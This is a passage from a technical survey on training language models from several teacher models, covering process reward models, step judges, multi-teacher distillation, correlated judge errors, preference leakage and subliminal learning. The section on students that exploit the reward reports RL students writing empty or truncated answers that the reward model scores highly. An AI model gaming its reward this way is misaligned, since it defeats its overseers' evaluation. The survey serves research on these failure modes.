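Wrong solutions are worth this effort because long ones often contain good steps. When Yang and colleagues trained a 14B model on 19,000 solutions with wrong answers, it scored 41.7% on AIME 2024, compared with 52.8% when they trained it on the same number of solutions with right answers. In their main experiment, they used the verdicts directly, without training a new PRM. They trained the student on stored solutions with a penalty on wrong ones, and halved the penalty on steps that both judges had approved. The table gives the student's average score on AIME 2024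 and 2025, which was 60.08% before this training.

| Who approved the steps | Approved text, in tokens | Average AIME score |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody (full penalty everywhere) | – | 61.25 |
| PRM alone | 38 million | 63.08 |
| Claude alone | 65 million | 62.75 |
| Both | 26 million | 63.30 |

Using step verdicts helped, but adding Claude to the PRM raised the score by only 0.22 points, far too little to distinguish from chance on 60 problems. The PRM alone had the highest score on the 2025 problems, so these results only weakly support paying for a second judge.

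The token counts imply that the judges disagreed on 51 million of the 118 million tokens (43%), with only one approving. Treating this text as wrong was fairly harmless here because it only left the normal penalty in place. The same rule would be riskier for training a PRM. If two independent judges were 90% and 80% accurate and half of all steps were right, half of the disputed steps would also be right, and the PRM would learn to reject them.

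### Judges that reason first

A classifier gives its verdict without any written reasoning. In *STEPWISER*, Xiong, Zhao and colleagues (2025) trained a judge that writes an analysis of the step before giving its verdict. They estimated the chance of success before and after each step from 16 continuations, and turned the results into right-or-wrong labels. They then trained the judge by reinforcement learning, with a reward of 1 whenever its verdict matched the label.

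With a 7B model, the reasoning judge scored 61.9 on ProcessBench, against 39.7 for a classifier trained on the same kind of labels. These labels took account of whether a step improved the chance of success. The judge's score fell to 53.8 with labels that only required one successful continuation. In a version that scored 60.5, removing either the written analysis or the balancing of right and wrong labels lowered the score to 47.9. Without balancing, the judge approved steps too readily because slightly more than half of that version's labels (56.5%) were "right".

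Taking the majority of eight verdicts from the same judge added only about two points. Computing the labels took about 14 days on eight A100 GPUs, and training the judge took another five. None of the labels came from outside teachers, but the same training could use teachers' verdicts and avoid most of the continuations.

The reasoning judge led the classifier by 22 points at finding mistakes, but by only 1.4 points when each was used to help a student model solve problems. Xiong and colleagues let a 7B student rewrite each rejected step up to five times. The student's accuracy on 500 competition problems rose from 73.3% to 78.3% with the judge and to 76.9% with the classifier.

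Gadetsky and colleagues used neither step labels nor known answers. They gave Qwen2.5-14B a batch of about 13 solutions, with a plus or minus sign after each step up to a proposed first mistake. The probabilities the model assigned to the signs measured how plausible the proposal was. They then trained a PRM, built from the same model, to propose plausible positions. On the four parts of ProcessBench, the PRM scored between 39.8 and 58.3, 8 to 13 points higher than the original model judging one solution at a time. In a best-of-eight test, it matched a PRM trained on human labels for the same solutions (60.1% against 60.0%). The method requires the judge's token probabilities, so a developer can't normally use it with an outside teacher.

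### Students that exploit the reward

Reinforcement learning trains the student to produce whatever the PRM scores highly. This can work well. With a reward from Math-Shepherd's PRM after every step, the older Mistral-7B improved from 77.9% to 84.1% on grade-school arithmetic, compared with 81.8% when a reward model scored only the whole solution. But the student can also learn to produce text that scores highly for reasons other than correctness. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* warns of this risk with any learned judge.

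Gadetsky and colleagues observed this with Qwen2.5-7B as the student. When the reward came from the PRM trained on human labels, the student began to write empty or nearly empty answers after about 30 updates, and the PRM scored these at about 0.65 out of 1. With the unsupervised PRM, the collapse came at around 100 updates, when the student began to write one correct opening step and stop. In one example, the PRM gave 0.99 to an answer that explained that $|2n-7| = 3$ has two cases but solved neither.

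The PRM's verdict was correct, since the step contained no mistake. The reward was roughly the lowest step score, so adding steps could only lower it. If each step has a 5% chance of containing a mistake, a one-step solution is free of mistakes 95% of the time, but a ten-step solution only about 60% of the time. A PRM trained only on whether steps are correct doesn't penalize the student for stopping early. Training on frontier teachers' verdicts would have the same problem unless the teachers also judged whether the solution was complete.

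To find the cause of the difference, Gadetsky and colleagues trained a third PRM with ordinary supervised training, using labels from the unsupervised PRM. With this PRM, the student no longer gave empty answers but put its entire solution into one long step. The kind of exploitation therefore seems to depend more on the labels than on the training method.

Adding a reward for correct final answers on 10% of the problems didn't reliably help, and with one 1.5B student, training collapsed earlier. When training didn't collapse, the unsupervised PRM was a useful reward. The 1.5B student averaged 47.3% on three mathematics benchmarks with it, compared with 43.2% when rewarded only for correct answers.

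A program that gives no reward to unfinished answers would stop the crudest tricks. The developer could also send the student's highest-scoring steps back to the teachers and retrain the PRM on their verdicts. This may not be easy, because when Lightman and colleagues repeatedly retrained the model that selected their solutions, the process became unstable, and they couldn't explain why.

### When is the extra stage worth it?

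A PRM makes the most sense when the developer needs far more verdicts than it can afford to get from the teachers. Suppose the student writes eight possible steps at each of 12,000 prefixes. Having three teachers judge them all takes 288,000 verdicts per round. A PRM can score the steps without further calls to the teachers, and the saving grows with every round. It can also help the finished student choose among its own steps, which DPO can't do. And it can learn from a verdict on a single step, even if no teacher has proposed a better one.

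Direct DPO is the better choice for one or two rounds with a few hundred or a few thousand well-checked pairs, as in Critical Step Optimization. If a program can check the final answers, reinforcement learning without teachers is still the first thing to try.

Accuracy also depends on the subject. Qwen's 72B PRM scored 78.3 on ProcessBench but averaged 37.4 on the scientific and logical problems that Sun and colleagues collected. On the same problems, GPT-5.5 averaged 50.1 without extended reasoning and 58.9 with it, and Gemini 3.8 Flash averaged about 64 either way. A PRM for science and logic needs training verdicts from those subjects, where its teachers will be less reliable than in mathematics.

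A developer may not need a PRM to choose among finished solutions. Liu had four models solve each problem independently and picked the answer that most of them reached. On 500 competition problems, this was right 96.6% of the time, compared with 94.6% for Qwen's 72B PRM and 95.6% for the best trained model in the comparison. However, the vote requires several full solutions to every new problem and does not evaluate individual steps.

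A developer can also combine the two stages by having the PRM rank the student's steps and then training the student on the resulting pairs with DPO. Because the pairs are fixed, the developer can inspect them for empty or unfinished steps before training. The student can still pick up subtler habits. In *PRO-Step*'s preference pairs, 37.7% of the chosen steps gave an answer, compared with 21.7% of the rejected ones, so a student could learn to stop searching sooner whether or not it has found enough information.

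## What changes when the teachers' token probabilities are available?

A process reward model gives each step one score. If a developer can run the teacher itself, it can score every token in the student's text by computing the probability that the teacher would have written that token. In 2026, many laboratories used such scores to merge several specialist models into one, a method called multi-teacher on-policy distillation.

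### The recipe

Ma, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *MOPD*, describe the version behind Xiaomi's MiMo-V2-Flash model:

1. Fine-tune a base model on examples from every subject.
2. Make one copy per subject, such as mathematics or software engineering, and train it further by reinforcement learning. These copies are the teachers.
3. Start the student from the model in step 1 and let it answer a question.
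4. Give the answer to the teacher for that subject, which computes its probabilities at every position.
5. Update the student to bring its probabilities closer to the teacher's, then repeat with new questions.

The loss is the reverse KL divergence, averaged over the tokens of the student's answer $y$:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{x,\;y \sim p_\theta}\Big[\frac{1}{|y|}\sum_t \sum_v p_\theta(v)\,\log\frac{p_\theta(v)}{q_d(v)}\Big]$$

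Here $p_\theta(v)$ and $q_d(v)$ are the probabilities that the student and the teacher for subject $d$ give to token $v$ at position $t$, after the question $x$ and the student's earlier tokens. The forward KL divergence in the first section weights each token by the teacher's probability, while this reverse KL weights it by the student's. Suppose the teacher splits its probability evenly between two good tokens and the student always writes the first. The reverse KL is then $\log 2 \approx 0.69$, while the forward KL is infinite. A small student trained with reverse KL can therefore settle on one good way to continue. It is still penalized heavily for tokens that the teacher would almost never write. *Muted Distillation* (2026) calls this behavior mode-seeking.

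Many developers use only the token that the student actually wrote, which gives a reward (an "advantage" in reinforcement learning) of

$$A_t = \log q_d(y_t) - \log p_\theta(y_t)$$

In the price example, the student wrote "20% of 100 is 20" when it should have taken 20% of 120. If the student gave "100" a probability of 60% and the teacher gave it 3%, the reward for that token is $\log 0.05 \approx -3.0$. The final "20" gets a reward near zero because 20% of 100 is 20, so both models give it a high probability. The penalty therefore falls on the token where the mistake began, whereas a step-level preference pair marks the whole sentence as rejected.

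Laboratories differ in how they compute the divergence and whether they combine it with other rewards. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes a student with more than ten specialist teachers, and computes the divergence over the full vocabulary because single-token estimates are noisy and often make training unstable. Ma and colleagues found single-token estimates good enough. *Micius-Flash* (2026) uses forward KL on the teacher's 32 most likely tokens. The *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026) adds a reward for the outcome, while the *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) uses the divergence as the entire objective.

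Ma and colleagues compared the recipe with other ways to combine the same three subjects in a 30B student. A score of 0 means no improvement over the starting model, and 1 means matching every specialist in its own subject.

| Method | Score |
|---|---|
| Multi-teacher on-policy distillation | 0.937 |
| Reinforcement learning on all subjects at once | 0.882 |
| Adding the specialists' parameter changes together | 0.857 |
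| SFT on text written by the specialists | 0.824 |
| Reinforcement learning on one subject after another | 0.775 |

More than half of the lead over the second method comes from 8 of 500 software tasks, so the lead may be partly chance. The comparison with SFT is more useful to someone who has only the teachers' text. SFT did slightly better at following instructions and slightly worse in mathematics, but it solved 23 fewer software tasks. Those tasks take up to 50 turns, and exposure bias can build up over the course of a task.

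### Why the teachers are usually the laboratory's own models

The loss needs the teacher's probabilities for text that the student wrote, and outside frontier models don't supply them. Laboratories therefore use specialist teachers that they have trained themselves. *MOPD-Router* (2026) lists GLM-5, Kimi K3, Nemotron-Cascade 2, MiMo-V2-Flash and DeepSeek-V4 among the models made this way.

A stronger teacher from elsewhere might not help even if it supplied the probabilities. Ma and colleagues replaced their mathematics specialist with Qwen3-235B, a much larger and stronger model, and kept everything else the same. Before distillation, the student scored 45.4% on AIME 2025 and 54.5% on AIME 2026. The specialist raised these scores to 51.5% and 65.3%, but with Qwen3-235B they were 45.6% and 51.6%. In a version that used the teacher's 64 most likely tokens, training collapsed and both scores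 fell below 1%.

The initial divergence between student and teacher was about five times as large with Qwen3-235B (0.19 against 0.04). Many of the student's tokens were unlikely under the new teacher, so the student received mostly penalties and little guidance towards anything better. Smaller updates might have prevented some of the damage. Training can also succeed when the teacher differs from the student, as it did for Agarwal and colleagues, whose teachers were larger models. But Qwen3-235B belongs to the same model family as the student's base model, and a frontier model from another company could easily diverge more from the student.

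### How often do specialist teachers conflict?

The standard recipe uses one teacher per question, but teachers can still conflict indirectly because they all train the same student. If the mathematics teacher's updates lower the probability of a common word and the coding teacher's updates raise it, the updates may partly cancel.

Gao, Chi and colleagues (2026), in *Open-MOPD*, tested whether this explains why merged students fall short. They trained specialists in mathematics, coding and instruction following from one 3B model. Three separate students, each with one teacher, averaged 31.55 on six benchmarks. A single student with all three teachers reached only 28.05, up from 25.67 before distillation. To measure conflict, they had all three teachers score every token the student wrote:

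$$c_t = \max_d \log q_d(y_t) - \min_d \log q_d(y_t)$$

If the teachers' highest probability for the token is 60% and their lowest is 20%, $c_t = \log 3 \approx 1.1$. The average $c_t$ was only 0.126, so the highest probability was typically about 1.13 times the lowest. The threshold for strong conflict was 1, and 0.62% of tokens exceeded it. The rate was 3.9% in instruction following and 0.31% in mathematics.

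Gao and colleagues then changed how the student learned from disputed tokens.

| Change | Effect on the average score |
|---|---|
| Remove the most disputed 1% of tokens | −0.52 |
| Remove the most disputed 5% | −0.73 |
| Remove the most disputed 20% | −0.75 |
| Average the three teachers wherever $c_t \le 1$ | −0.83 |

Removing disputed tokens didn't help, so conflict on them probably wasn't limiting the student. The losses are small, so some could be due to chance, and no control removed the same number of random tokens. Still, most of the loss came with the first 1% removed, which suggests that the student learns much of what a specialist teaches from a few disputed tokens. The last row fits this explanation, since averaging changed the target for more than 99% of tokens and diluted what each specialist had learned in its own subject.

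The main problem was answer length. Instruction-following made up 20% of the questions but only 1% of the tokens, because its answers averaged 409 tokens while other answers averaged about 10,500. Giving the subjects equal weight, shifting weight towards those where the student was furthest from its teacher, and using up-to-date student probabilities raised the score to 31.24. Part of that gain came from a change in batch settings, which alone raised the unmodified method's score to 29.28. When *MOPD-Router* reran the improved method with other models, the method beat the standard recipe in three of four settings.

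Frontier teachers may conflict more often than these three specialists, which all came from the same checkpoint and had little opportunity to grow apart. The measure $c_t$ also depends only on the probabilities teachers give the token the student wrote. If two teachers both give that token 10% but put the other 90% on different alternatives, $c_t$ is zero even though they disagree completely about what to write instead. Even at a rate of 0.31% per token, a mathematics solution of 10,500 tokens contains about 33 strongly disputed tokens, possibly spread over many steps.

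Other experiments don't rule out harmful conflict between teachers. *Eliciting Weak-to-Strong Generalization with On-Policy Reverse Distillation* (2026) reports signs of interference between four puzzle specialists, with the merged student doing worse on one puzzle than that puzzle's specialist.

### Choosing between teachers at each token

If several teachers score the same token, the simplest approach is to average their rewards. *MOPD-Router* tested this with three specialist teachers in four settings, and in each the student scored 0.9 to 2.5 points lower than with one teacher per question.

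Averaging can make the student favor a token that neither teacher prefers. Suppose one teacher gives tokens X, Y and Z probabilities of 80%, 1% and 19%, and another gives them 1%, 80% and 19%. For a single choice, minimizing the average reverse KL makes the student's target the normalized geometric mean of the two distributions, so the student would write Z 52% of the time and X and Y 24% each. *Understanding Off- vs On-Policy Distillation* (2026) proves that in longer texts the target also depends on the possible continuations. It favors tokens after which the teachers agree on how to continue.

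*MOPD-Router* had more success choosing teachers token by token. Its best rule, ExpertAlign, uses the model from which all the teachers were trained. At each token, it compares how the teacher's training changed that model's probabilities with how the teacher would now change the student's. If both changes go in the same direction, the correction probably reflects the teacher's specialty, and the teacher gets more weight. If they go in opposite directions, the teacher gets no weight.

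ExpertAlign scored 2.3 to 5.0 points higher than using one teacher per question, even though it ignored the subject labels. Restricting its rule to the specialist in the question's subject lowered the score by 2.4 points for one student and 2.8 for another, so the other specialists helped. Giving more weight to the more confident teacher worked much worse, partly because the mathematics teacher was nearly always the most confident.

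*Every Token Needs Its Own Teacher* (2026) instead takes a majority vote among the teachers on whether each token should become more or less likely, then follows the teacher in that majority that is furthest from the student. All of its teachers are the student model itself, given different extra information.

### One teacher to follow and one to avoid

*DUET* (Li, Li and Que, 2026) deliberately creates disagreement between two teachers to make a model obey prohibitions in its instructions, such as a ban on revealing customers' data. The teachers are copies of the same model. The positive teacher sees the prohibition and the negative teacher doesn't, so the prohibition probably matters at the tokens where they differ.

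The student writes an answer, and both teachers compute their probabilities, $p^+$ and $p^-$, at every position. DUET measures disagreement by averaging the KL divergence in both directions:

$$d_t = \tfrac{1}{2}\Big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p^+ \,\|\, p^-) + D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p^- \,\|\, p^+)\Big]$$

Unlike $c_t$, this takes account of the alternatives the student didn't write. DUET keeps the 10% of tokens with the highest values in each answer, plus two neighbors on each side. At these tokens, the loss has three parts, each with its own weight:

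$$\lambda_1 D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p^+ \,\|\, p_\theta) \;+\; \lambda_2 \sum_v \max\big(p^-(v) - p^+(v),\,0\big)\,p_\theta(v) \;+\; \lambda_3 D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p^{\text{adj}} \,\|\, p_\theta)$$

The first part uses forward KL to pull the student towards the positive teacher. The second penalizes the student for giving probability to tokens that the negative teacher rates as more likely than the positive teacher does. Suppose the next token could start either a refusal or a customer's account number. The positive teacher gives the refusal 70% and the account number 10%, and the negative teacher gives the reverse. The teachers' probabilities for the account number differ by 0.6, so if the student gives it 50%, the second part is $0.6 \times 0.5 = 0.3$. This penalty falls as the student's probability for the account number falls.

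The third part uses an exaggerated target, $p^{\text{adj}}$, which moves the positive teacher's raw scores further from the negative teacher's. If it moves them by the full difference, the account number's probability drops from 10% to about 0.3%. A separate term trains the student to keep answering harmless requests.

The main test had 600 requests that invited a violation and 100 harmless ones, and another model judged the answers. The table gives percentages for a 1.5B student with a 7B teacher.

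| Training | Prohibition obeyed | Harmless request answered |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.5 | 79.0 |
| One teacher, reverse KL | 54.8 | 91.0 |
| DUET on all tokens | 66.0 | 88.0 |
| DUET on text written by the teacher | 58.3 | 90.0 |
| DUET | 72.3 | 93.0 |

DUET's lead over a single teacher is about 105 requests, far too large to be due to chance. With a newer 1.7B student, DUET obeyed the prohibition 83.8% of the time and the best single-teacher method 81.3%, a difference of only 15 requests. Selecting the disputed tokens helped, but adding the second teacher helped even when training used all tokens.

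Li and colleagues argue that only the prohibition can cause the disagreement. This is slightly too strong, because the positive teacher also gets a short reminder to comply and to decide carefully whether to refuse. The design still removes most of the differences, such as style or ability, that complicate disagreements between separate frontier models. It also settles in advance which teacher to follow, which is not settled when two frontier models disagree.

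### Teachers that debate before scoring

In *MAD-OPD* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), two different teachers first try to resolve their disagreement. For an agent, one step of training works as follows:

1. The student writes its next action.
2. Each teacher answers the same situation independently.
3. Each reads both answers, revises its own, and reports its confidence from 0 to 100.
4. Both teachers read the student's action with the debate in their input and compute a probability for every token. The student never sees the debate.
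5. The student moves towards both teachers, with more weight on the more confident one.

With $s$ for the situation, $H$ for the debate and $c_k$ for teacher $k$'s confidence, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\Big[\frac{1}{|y|}\sum_t \sum_k w_k\, D\big(q_k(\cdot \mid s, H, y_{<t}),\; p_\theta(\cdot \mid s, y_{<t})\big)\Big], \qquad w_k = \frac{e^{c_k/100}}{\sum_j e^{c_j/100}}$$

$D$ is reverse KL for code and the Jensen–Shannon divergence for agent tasks. The Jensen–Shannon divergence compares each model's distribution with the average of the two and never exceeds $\log 2$. Reverse KL has no such bound and can become extremely large when a teacher with the debate in its context assigns almost no probability to the student's token. In tests with a 4B student, the Jensen–Shannon divergence did better on agent tasks (25.7 against 22.2) and reverse KL did better on code (48.1 against 44.7).

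The next table shows that student's average scores with teachers of 14B and 8B parameters.

| Training | Agent tasks | Code |
|---|---|---|
| None | 18.7 | 41.5 |
| 14B teacher alone | 23.3 | 44.4 |
| Both teachers, averaged | 24.1 | 42.0 |
| Debate, equal weights | 24.0 | 46.6 |
| Debate, weighted by confidence | 25.7 | 48.1 |

Wang and colleagues tested MAD-OPD on six combinations of teachers and student. It had the best overall average in all six, while plain averaging scored below the stronger teacher alone in four. They used scores on two of the five benchmarks to choose which version of each student to report. On the other three, the 4B student still beat single-teacher training by between 2 and 3 points.

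Debate clearly helped with code. On agent tasks, it beat averaging only with the confidence weights, which is surprising because those weights hardly vary. Confidences of 90 and 60 give weights of 57% and 43%, and even 100 and 0 give only 73% and 27%. The agent scores come from single runs, so some of that gain may be due to chance.

It is also unclear whether the second teacher helped. All the models ran with their built-in reasoning switched off, so the debate was the teachers' only chance to work on the problem before scoring the student. A single teacher that first drafted and revised its own answer might have done as well, but none of the comparisons includes such a teacher.

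### What carries over to teachers that return only text?

None of these losses works without token probabilities, but parts of the methods do.

| Method | What else it needs | What would work with text alone |
|---|---|---|
| Standard recipe | A shared vocabulary, and preferably a shared origin | Asking a teacher to continue the student's text |
| Open-MOPD's $c_t$ | Every teacher's probability for the same token | Comparing the steps that teachers propose |
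| ExpertAlign | The model from which all the teachers were trained | Nothing |
| DUET | Two teachers with the same weights, and a shared vocabulary | Asking one teacher with and without key information |
| MAD-OPD | A shared vocabulary | The debate |

Companies use different token vocabularies, so their models divide text differently. One tokenizer may treat "120" as a single token and another as "12" and "0", so the teachers' probabilities at a given position don't refer to the same piece of text. Adding up the log-probabilities of a whole step makes them roughly comparable, but gives only one number per step. Training on the teachers' text alone avoids the problem, because the student's own tokenizer can process anything a teacher writes. *Stepwise-Querying* (2026), for example, distills from DeepSeek-V4-Pro and GLM-5.2, one at a time, using only the solutions they write.

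Repeated sampling can't replace token probabilities, because even one call per token would take 31,500 calls to compare three teachers on one 10,500-token solution. Sampling is more realistic for whole steps, as in the similarity score by Hamidieh and colleagues.

A developer could easily adapt DUET's contrast between two versions of one teacher by asking the same frontier model for the next step twice from the student's prefix, once with a rule or the known answer and once without. If the two steps differ in effect, the informed step becomes the chosen one and the other becomes the rejected one. Because both steps come from the same model, style would reveal less about the label than it does with two companies' models. The developer would still have to repeat the calls and make sure that the informed step doesn't just give the answer away. DUET's results are not direct evidence about such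 pairs, because its losses use the teachers' token probabilities and never compare two written steps.

The warning against averaging probably carries over, since in two sets of experiments averaging often did worse than following one suitable teacher. Open-MOPD's finding that disputed tokens are worth keeping is harder to transfer. Gao and colleagues always knew from the subject label which teacher to follow, so their experiment provides little evidence about disputes that nobody has settled.

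A developer could also combine text from frontier models with token probabilities from a local model. In MAD-OPD, the debate is ordinary text, so frontier models could write it, and an open model with the student's vocabulary could score the student's tokens after reading it. MT-SDPO already works in a similar way, with a copy of the student reading the teachers' comments, but it improved only two of five students. The gains may be limited by how well the local model can use the advice.

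## Which errors and biases do teachers share and pass on?

Comparing teachers cannot reveal a mistake that they all make. Teachers can also pass on habits and preferences unrelated to the task. Using models from several companies should reduce both problems, but only to the extent that the models differ.

### How much do the errors of different models overlap?

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg et al., 2025) compares the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions from HELM, a Stanford leaderboard. When both models in a pair got a question wrong, they picked the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average. Random picks among the three wrong options would match 33% of the time. For 349 models on a Hugging Face leaderboard, the rate was 42%, compared with 13% for random picks.

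The errors of more accurate models overlapped more, even when the models came from different companies. On HELM, two models from the same company matched 2.2 points more often than other pairs, while two models that were each one standard deviation more accurate than average matched about 13.5 points more often. On the Hugging Face questions, sharing a company mattered slightly more than accuracy (6.6 points against 5.0). Part of the overlap may come from the questions themselves, because one wrong option is often more tempting than the others, and a mistake in the answer key marks every good model wrong for the same correct answer.

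Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the same trend among 130 models with a measure that corrects for accuracy:

$$\kappa = \frac{c_{\text{obs}} - c_{\text{exp}}}{1 - c_{\text{exp}}}$$

Here $c_{\text{obs}}$ is how often two models agree, and $c_{\text{exp}}$ is how often two independent models with the same accuracies would agree. Two independent models that are each 90% accurate would agree on about 81% of questions. If two models with those accuracies agree on 90% instead, $\kappa$ is about 0.47. The full measure uses the models' probabilities, but it can also be computed from answers alone, so a developer can apply it to outside teachers.

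Work from 2026 extends this to judges and to newer models. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. A hundred people had labeled each item, and their majority counted as correct. The average correlation between two judges' errors was $\bar\phi = 0.391$. A standard formula from survey statistics converts this into an effective number of independent votes:

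$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1+(k-1)\,\bar\phi} = \frac{9}{1 + 8 \times 0.391} \approx 2.2$$

With the same correlation, three teachers would be worth about 1.7 independent votes. All nine judges were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, compared with less than one expected if their errors were independent. When they were unanimous, they were right 90.9% of the time. The panel did no better than its best member on this dataset and worse on two others. More sophisticated vote weighting recovered at most 11% of the accuracy lost to correlation, even with access to the correct answers.

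Kohli deliberately included many items that people also disagree about, so a judge's "error" was sometimes a defensible reading. Mathematical steps are less open to interpretation. But the effective number of votes was also 2.0 when the judges compared two answers, a task closer to choosing between steps.

Measuring pairs of models can even understate the problem. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, tested 67 models from 21 providers, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. All 67 failed on 17 of 330 competition problems, or 5.2%. A statistical model fitted to the correlations between pairs predicted only 2.3%. No vote or judge can pick the right answer on those problems, because no model proposed it. (Seventeen problems is a small sample, and faulty reference answers could account for some of them.)

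*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters. This overlap looks even larger, but the measure is harder to interpret because two forecasters who always say 50% have perfectly correlated errors, even if neither has made an avoidable mistake.

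### What does a different model family change?

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, had 15 open models judge whether claims were true. To compare model families, they used probes, simple classifiers that read a verdict from a model's internal activations. The table shows the correlation between two models' errors, as measured in this study and in Chen's.

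| Comparison | Same family | Different families |
|---|---|---|
| Chen, several benchmarks | 0.53 | 0.46 |
| Chen, one harder benchmark | 0.40 | 0.38 |
| Gorbett and colleagues, first type of probe | 0.36 | 0.26 |
| Gorbett and colleagues, second type of probe | 0.42 | 0.35 |

The correlation is always lower across families, but it never comes close to zero. If two teachers have error rates $p_1$ and $p_2$ and their errors have a correlation of $\rho$, the share of steps on which both are wrong is

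$$p_1 p_2 + \rho\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}$$

If the teachers with 90% and 80% accuracy in the earlier example made independent errors, both would be wrong 2% of the time. That rises to 8.4% with an error correlation of 0.53 and to 7.5% with one of 0.46. Choosing a teacher from another family would therefore remove about a tenth of the shared errors, leaving almost four times as many as independent teachers would have.

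The benefit of using a teacher from another family can disappear in practice, because that teacher may also make more mistakes. Gorbett and colleagues measured how often two models both accepted a false claim. With the first type of probe, the rate was 9.8% within families and 8.9% across them. With the second, it was 8.4% within families and 8.9% across them.

### Catching mistakes that every teacher makes

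A developer can detect some shared mistakes without knowing the right answers, by asking each teacher separately about a claim and its opposite. In the price example, these could be "the final price is below 100" and "the final price is 100 or more". A teacher that accepts both must be wrong about one of them, and if two teachers accept both, they share a mistake. Gorbett and colleagues caught between 30% and 78% of the shared mistakes in the models' direct answers this way, after correcting for the models' tendency to say yes. The check can't catch a mistake that a teacher makes consistently. If two teachers both calculate that the price returns to 100, they will accept the second claim and reject the first, so the check will miss their shared mistake.

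A developer can also choose teachers whose errors are likely to differ. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, measured how well a compression program could shrink two models' responses together compared with separately, then subtracted the part that response length and the mix of characters would predict. The remainder reflects how similarly the two models structure their text. Among 38 models, pairs with more similar structure also shared more wrong answers on ten unrelated benchmarks, though the link was modest (a correlation of about 0.2 after controlling for accuracy and similarity in meaning). Groups of five models chosen for their differences gave about 10% fewer wrong majority answers than equally capable groups. The method needs only text, so it would work with outside teachers.

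Checking outcomes is still the most dependable approach. A developer who normally runs branch rollouts only on disputed steps could also run them on a small random sample of agreed steps to estimate how often the teachers are wrong together.

### Judges that favor themselves and their relatives

When one of the teachers also picks the winning step, it may prefer its own. Earlier studies found that language models rate their own text too highly, and the obvious remedy is to use a different model as the judge. Goel and colleagues tested whether this is enough. Nine judges marked the written answers of 39 models as right or wrong without seeing the correct answers. Qwen2.5-72B marked as right 71% of the answers from Qwen2.5-7B, a smaller model from the same family, and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, although Llama scored 51% on a multiple-choice version of the questions and Qwen2.5-7B scored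 41%.

All nine judges gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled their own. After controlling for accuracy, the correlation between similarity and score ranged from 0.35 to 0.65. One cause, which doesn't require favoritism, is that a judge has no basis for rejecting a wrong answer it would also give. Kim and colleagues found that judges overrated models weaker than themselves for this reason and underrated stronger ones, whose correct answers the judges mistook for errors.

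A developer can reduce self-preference by barring a teacher from judging disputes that involve its own step. Similarity between judge and teacher remains a problem, so Kim and colleagues recommend using known answers to measure the bias separately for each pair of judge and judged model.

Preference leakage is a related bias that affects the test of the finished student, when a judge overrates a student because it learned from that judge or a related model. In *Preference Leakage*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answer 30,000 prompts, and fine-tuned a separate copy of a student on each model's answers. The three models then judged the students against each other.

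Their leakage score compares the win rate a student gets from its own teacher with the average of the rates it gets from both teachers. If its own teacher gives it 62% and the other gives it 38%, the average is 50%, and the score is 24% because 62% is 24% higher than 50%. With Mistral-7B as the student, the score was 23.6% for GPT-4o and Gemini, 16.4% for Llama and Gemini, and about zero for GPT-4o and Llama. The next table shows how the score for GPT-4o and Gemini varied with the relationship between the judge and the model that wrote the training data.

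| Relationship | Leakage score |
|---|---|
| Same model | 23.6% |
| The writer had itself learned from the judge's answers | 19.3% to 22.3% |
| Same family, similar generation | 8.9% |
| Same family, older generation | 2.8% |

Leakage also fell to 5.2% when the student trained by DPO instead of SFT. Li and colleagues suggest that pairwise training passes on less of the data's surface detail. Another likely reason is that the DPO teachers only chose between two responses, so the student didn't have to imitate a teacher's own writing. This also supports building pairs from the student's own steps and using the teachers only to pick the better one.

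The judges couldn't recognize their own students' text much better than chance, so telling them to be fair is unlikely to help. In a test against human verdicts, telling the judge to be fair left the bias at about 18 points, and having it write out its reasoning before the verdict lowered the bias only to 15.6. Correcting the judge's scores with a held-out set lowered it to 7.3. Rewriting responses to remove a distinctive style lowered the leakage score for GPT-4o and Gemini from 17.5% to 9.0%, although ordinary paraphrasing did not reduce the bias in the test against human verdicts.

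A student with teachers from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google is related to the flagship models of all three companies, so its developer would need to test it using known answers, human judges or a capable model from a fourth company.

### Traits that pass through unrelated data

A student can pick up a teacher's trait from text that shows no sign of it. Cloud and colleagues discovered this effect, called subliminal learning, in 2025. Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026), in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, describe the standard experiment:

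1. A prompt tells the teacher that it loves owls.
2. The teacher continues short sequences of numbers, and a program discards any reply that contains anything else.
3. A student that starts from the same base model trains on the sequences by SFT, without the prompt about owls.
4. Asked for its favorite animal, the student often names the owl.

Cloud and colleagues' theory assumes that the teacher and student start with the same parameters. An update that makes the student's output more like the teacher's then also moves the student's parameters towards the teacher's, whatever the text is about. Cloud and colleagues found no transfer between models that started from different parameters.

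The training method also affects how strongly a teacher's bias transfers. When Feng and colleagues trained students on 25,800 sequences from a cat-loving teacher, a student that could change all its parameters named the cat 3% of the time, compared with 87% for one restricted to a very small low-rank adapter (LoRA), a common way to fine-tune with fewer computing resources. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) had concluded that such adapters cause the effect. Feng and colleagues reject this because other restrictions on how much a student can change also strengthened transfer, as did more data.

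Two studies support the view that teacher and student need the same base model for transfer. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) reports that preferences for three animals did not transfer between OLMo and Qwen models in either direction. In *Beyond Owls* (2026), a teacher that was good at counting letters answered unrelated instructions. Training on those answers improved letter counting in a student with the same base model, but a Nemotron student scored 9.5%, against 9.3% for a control.

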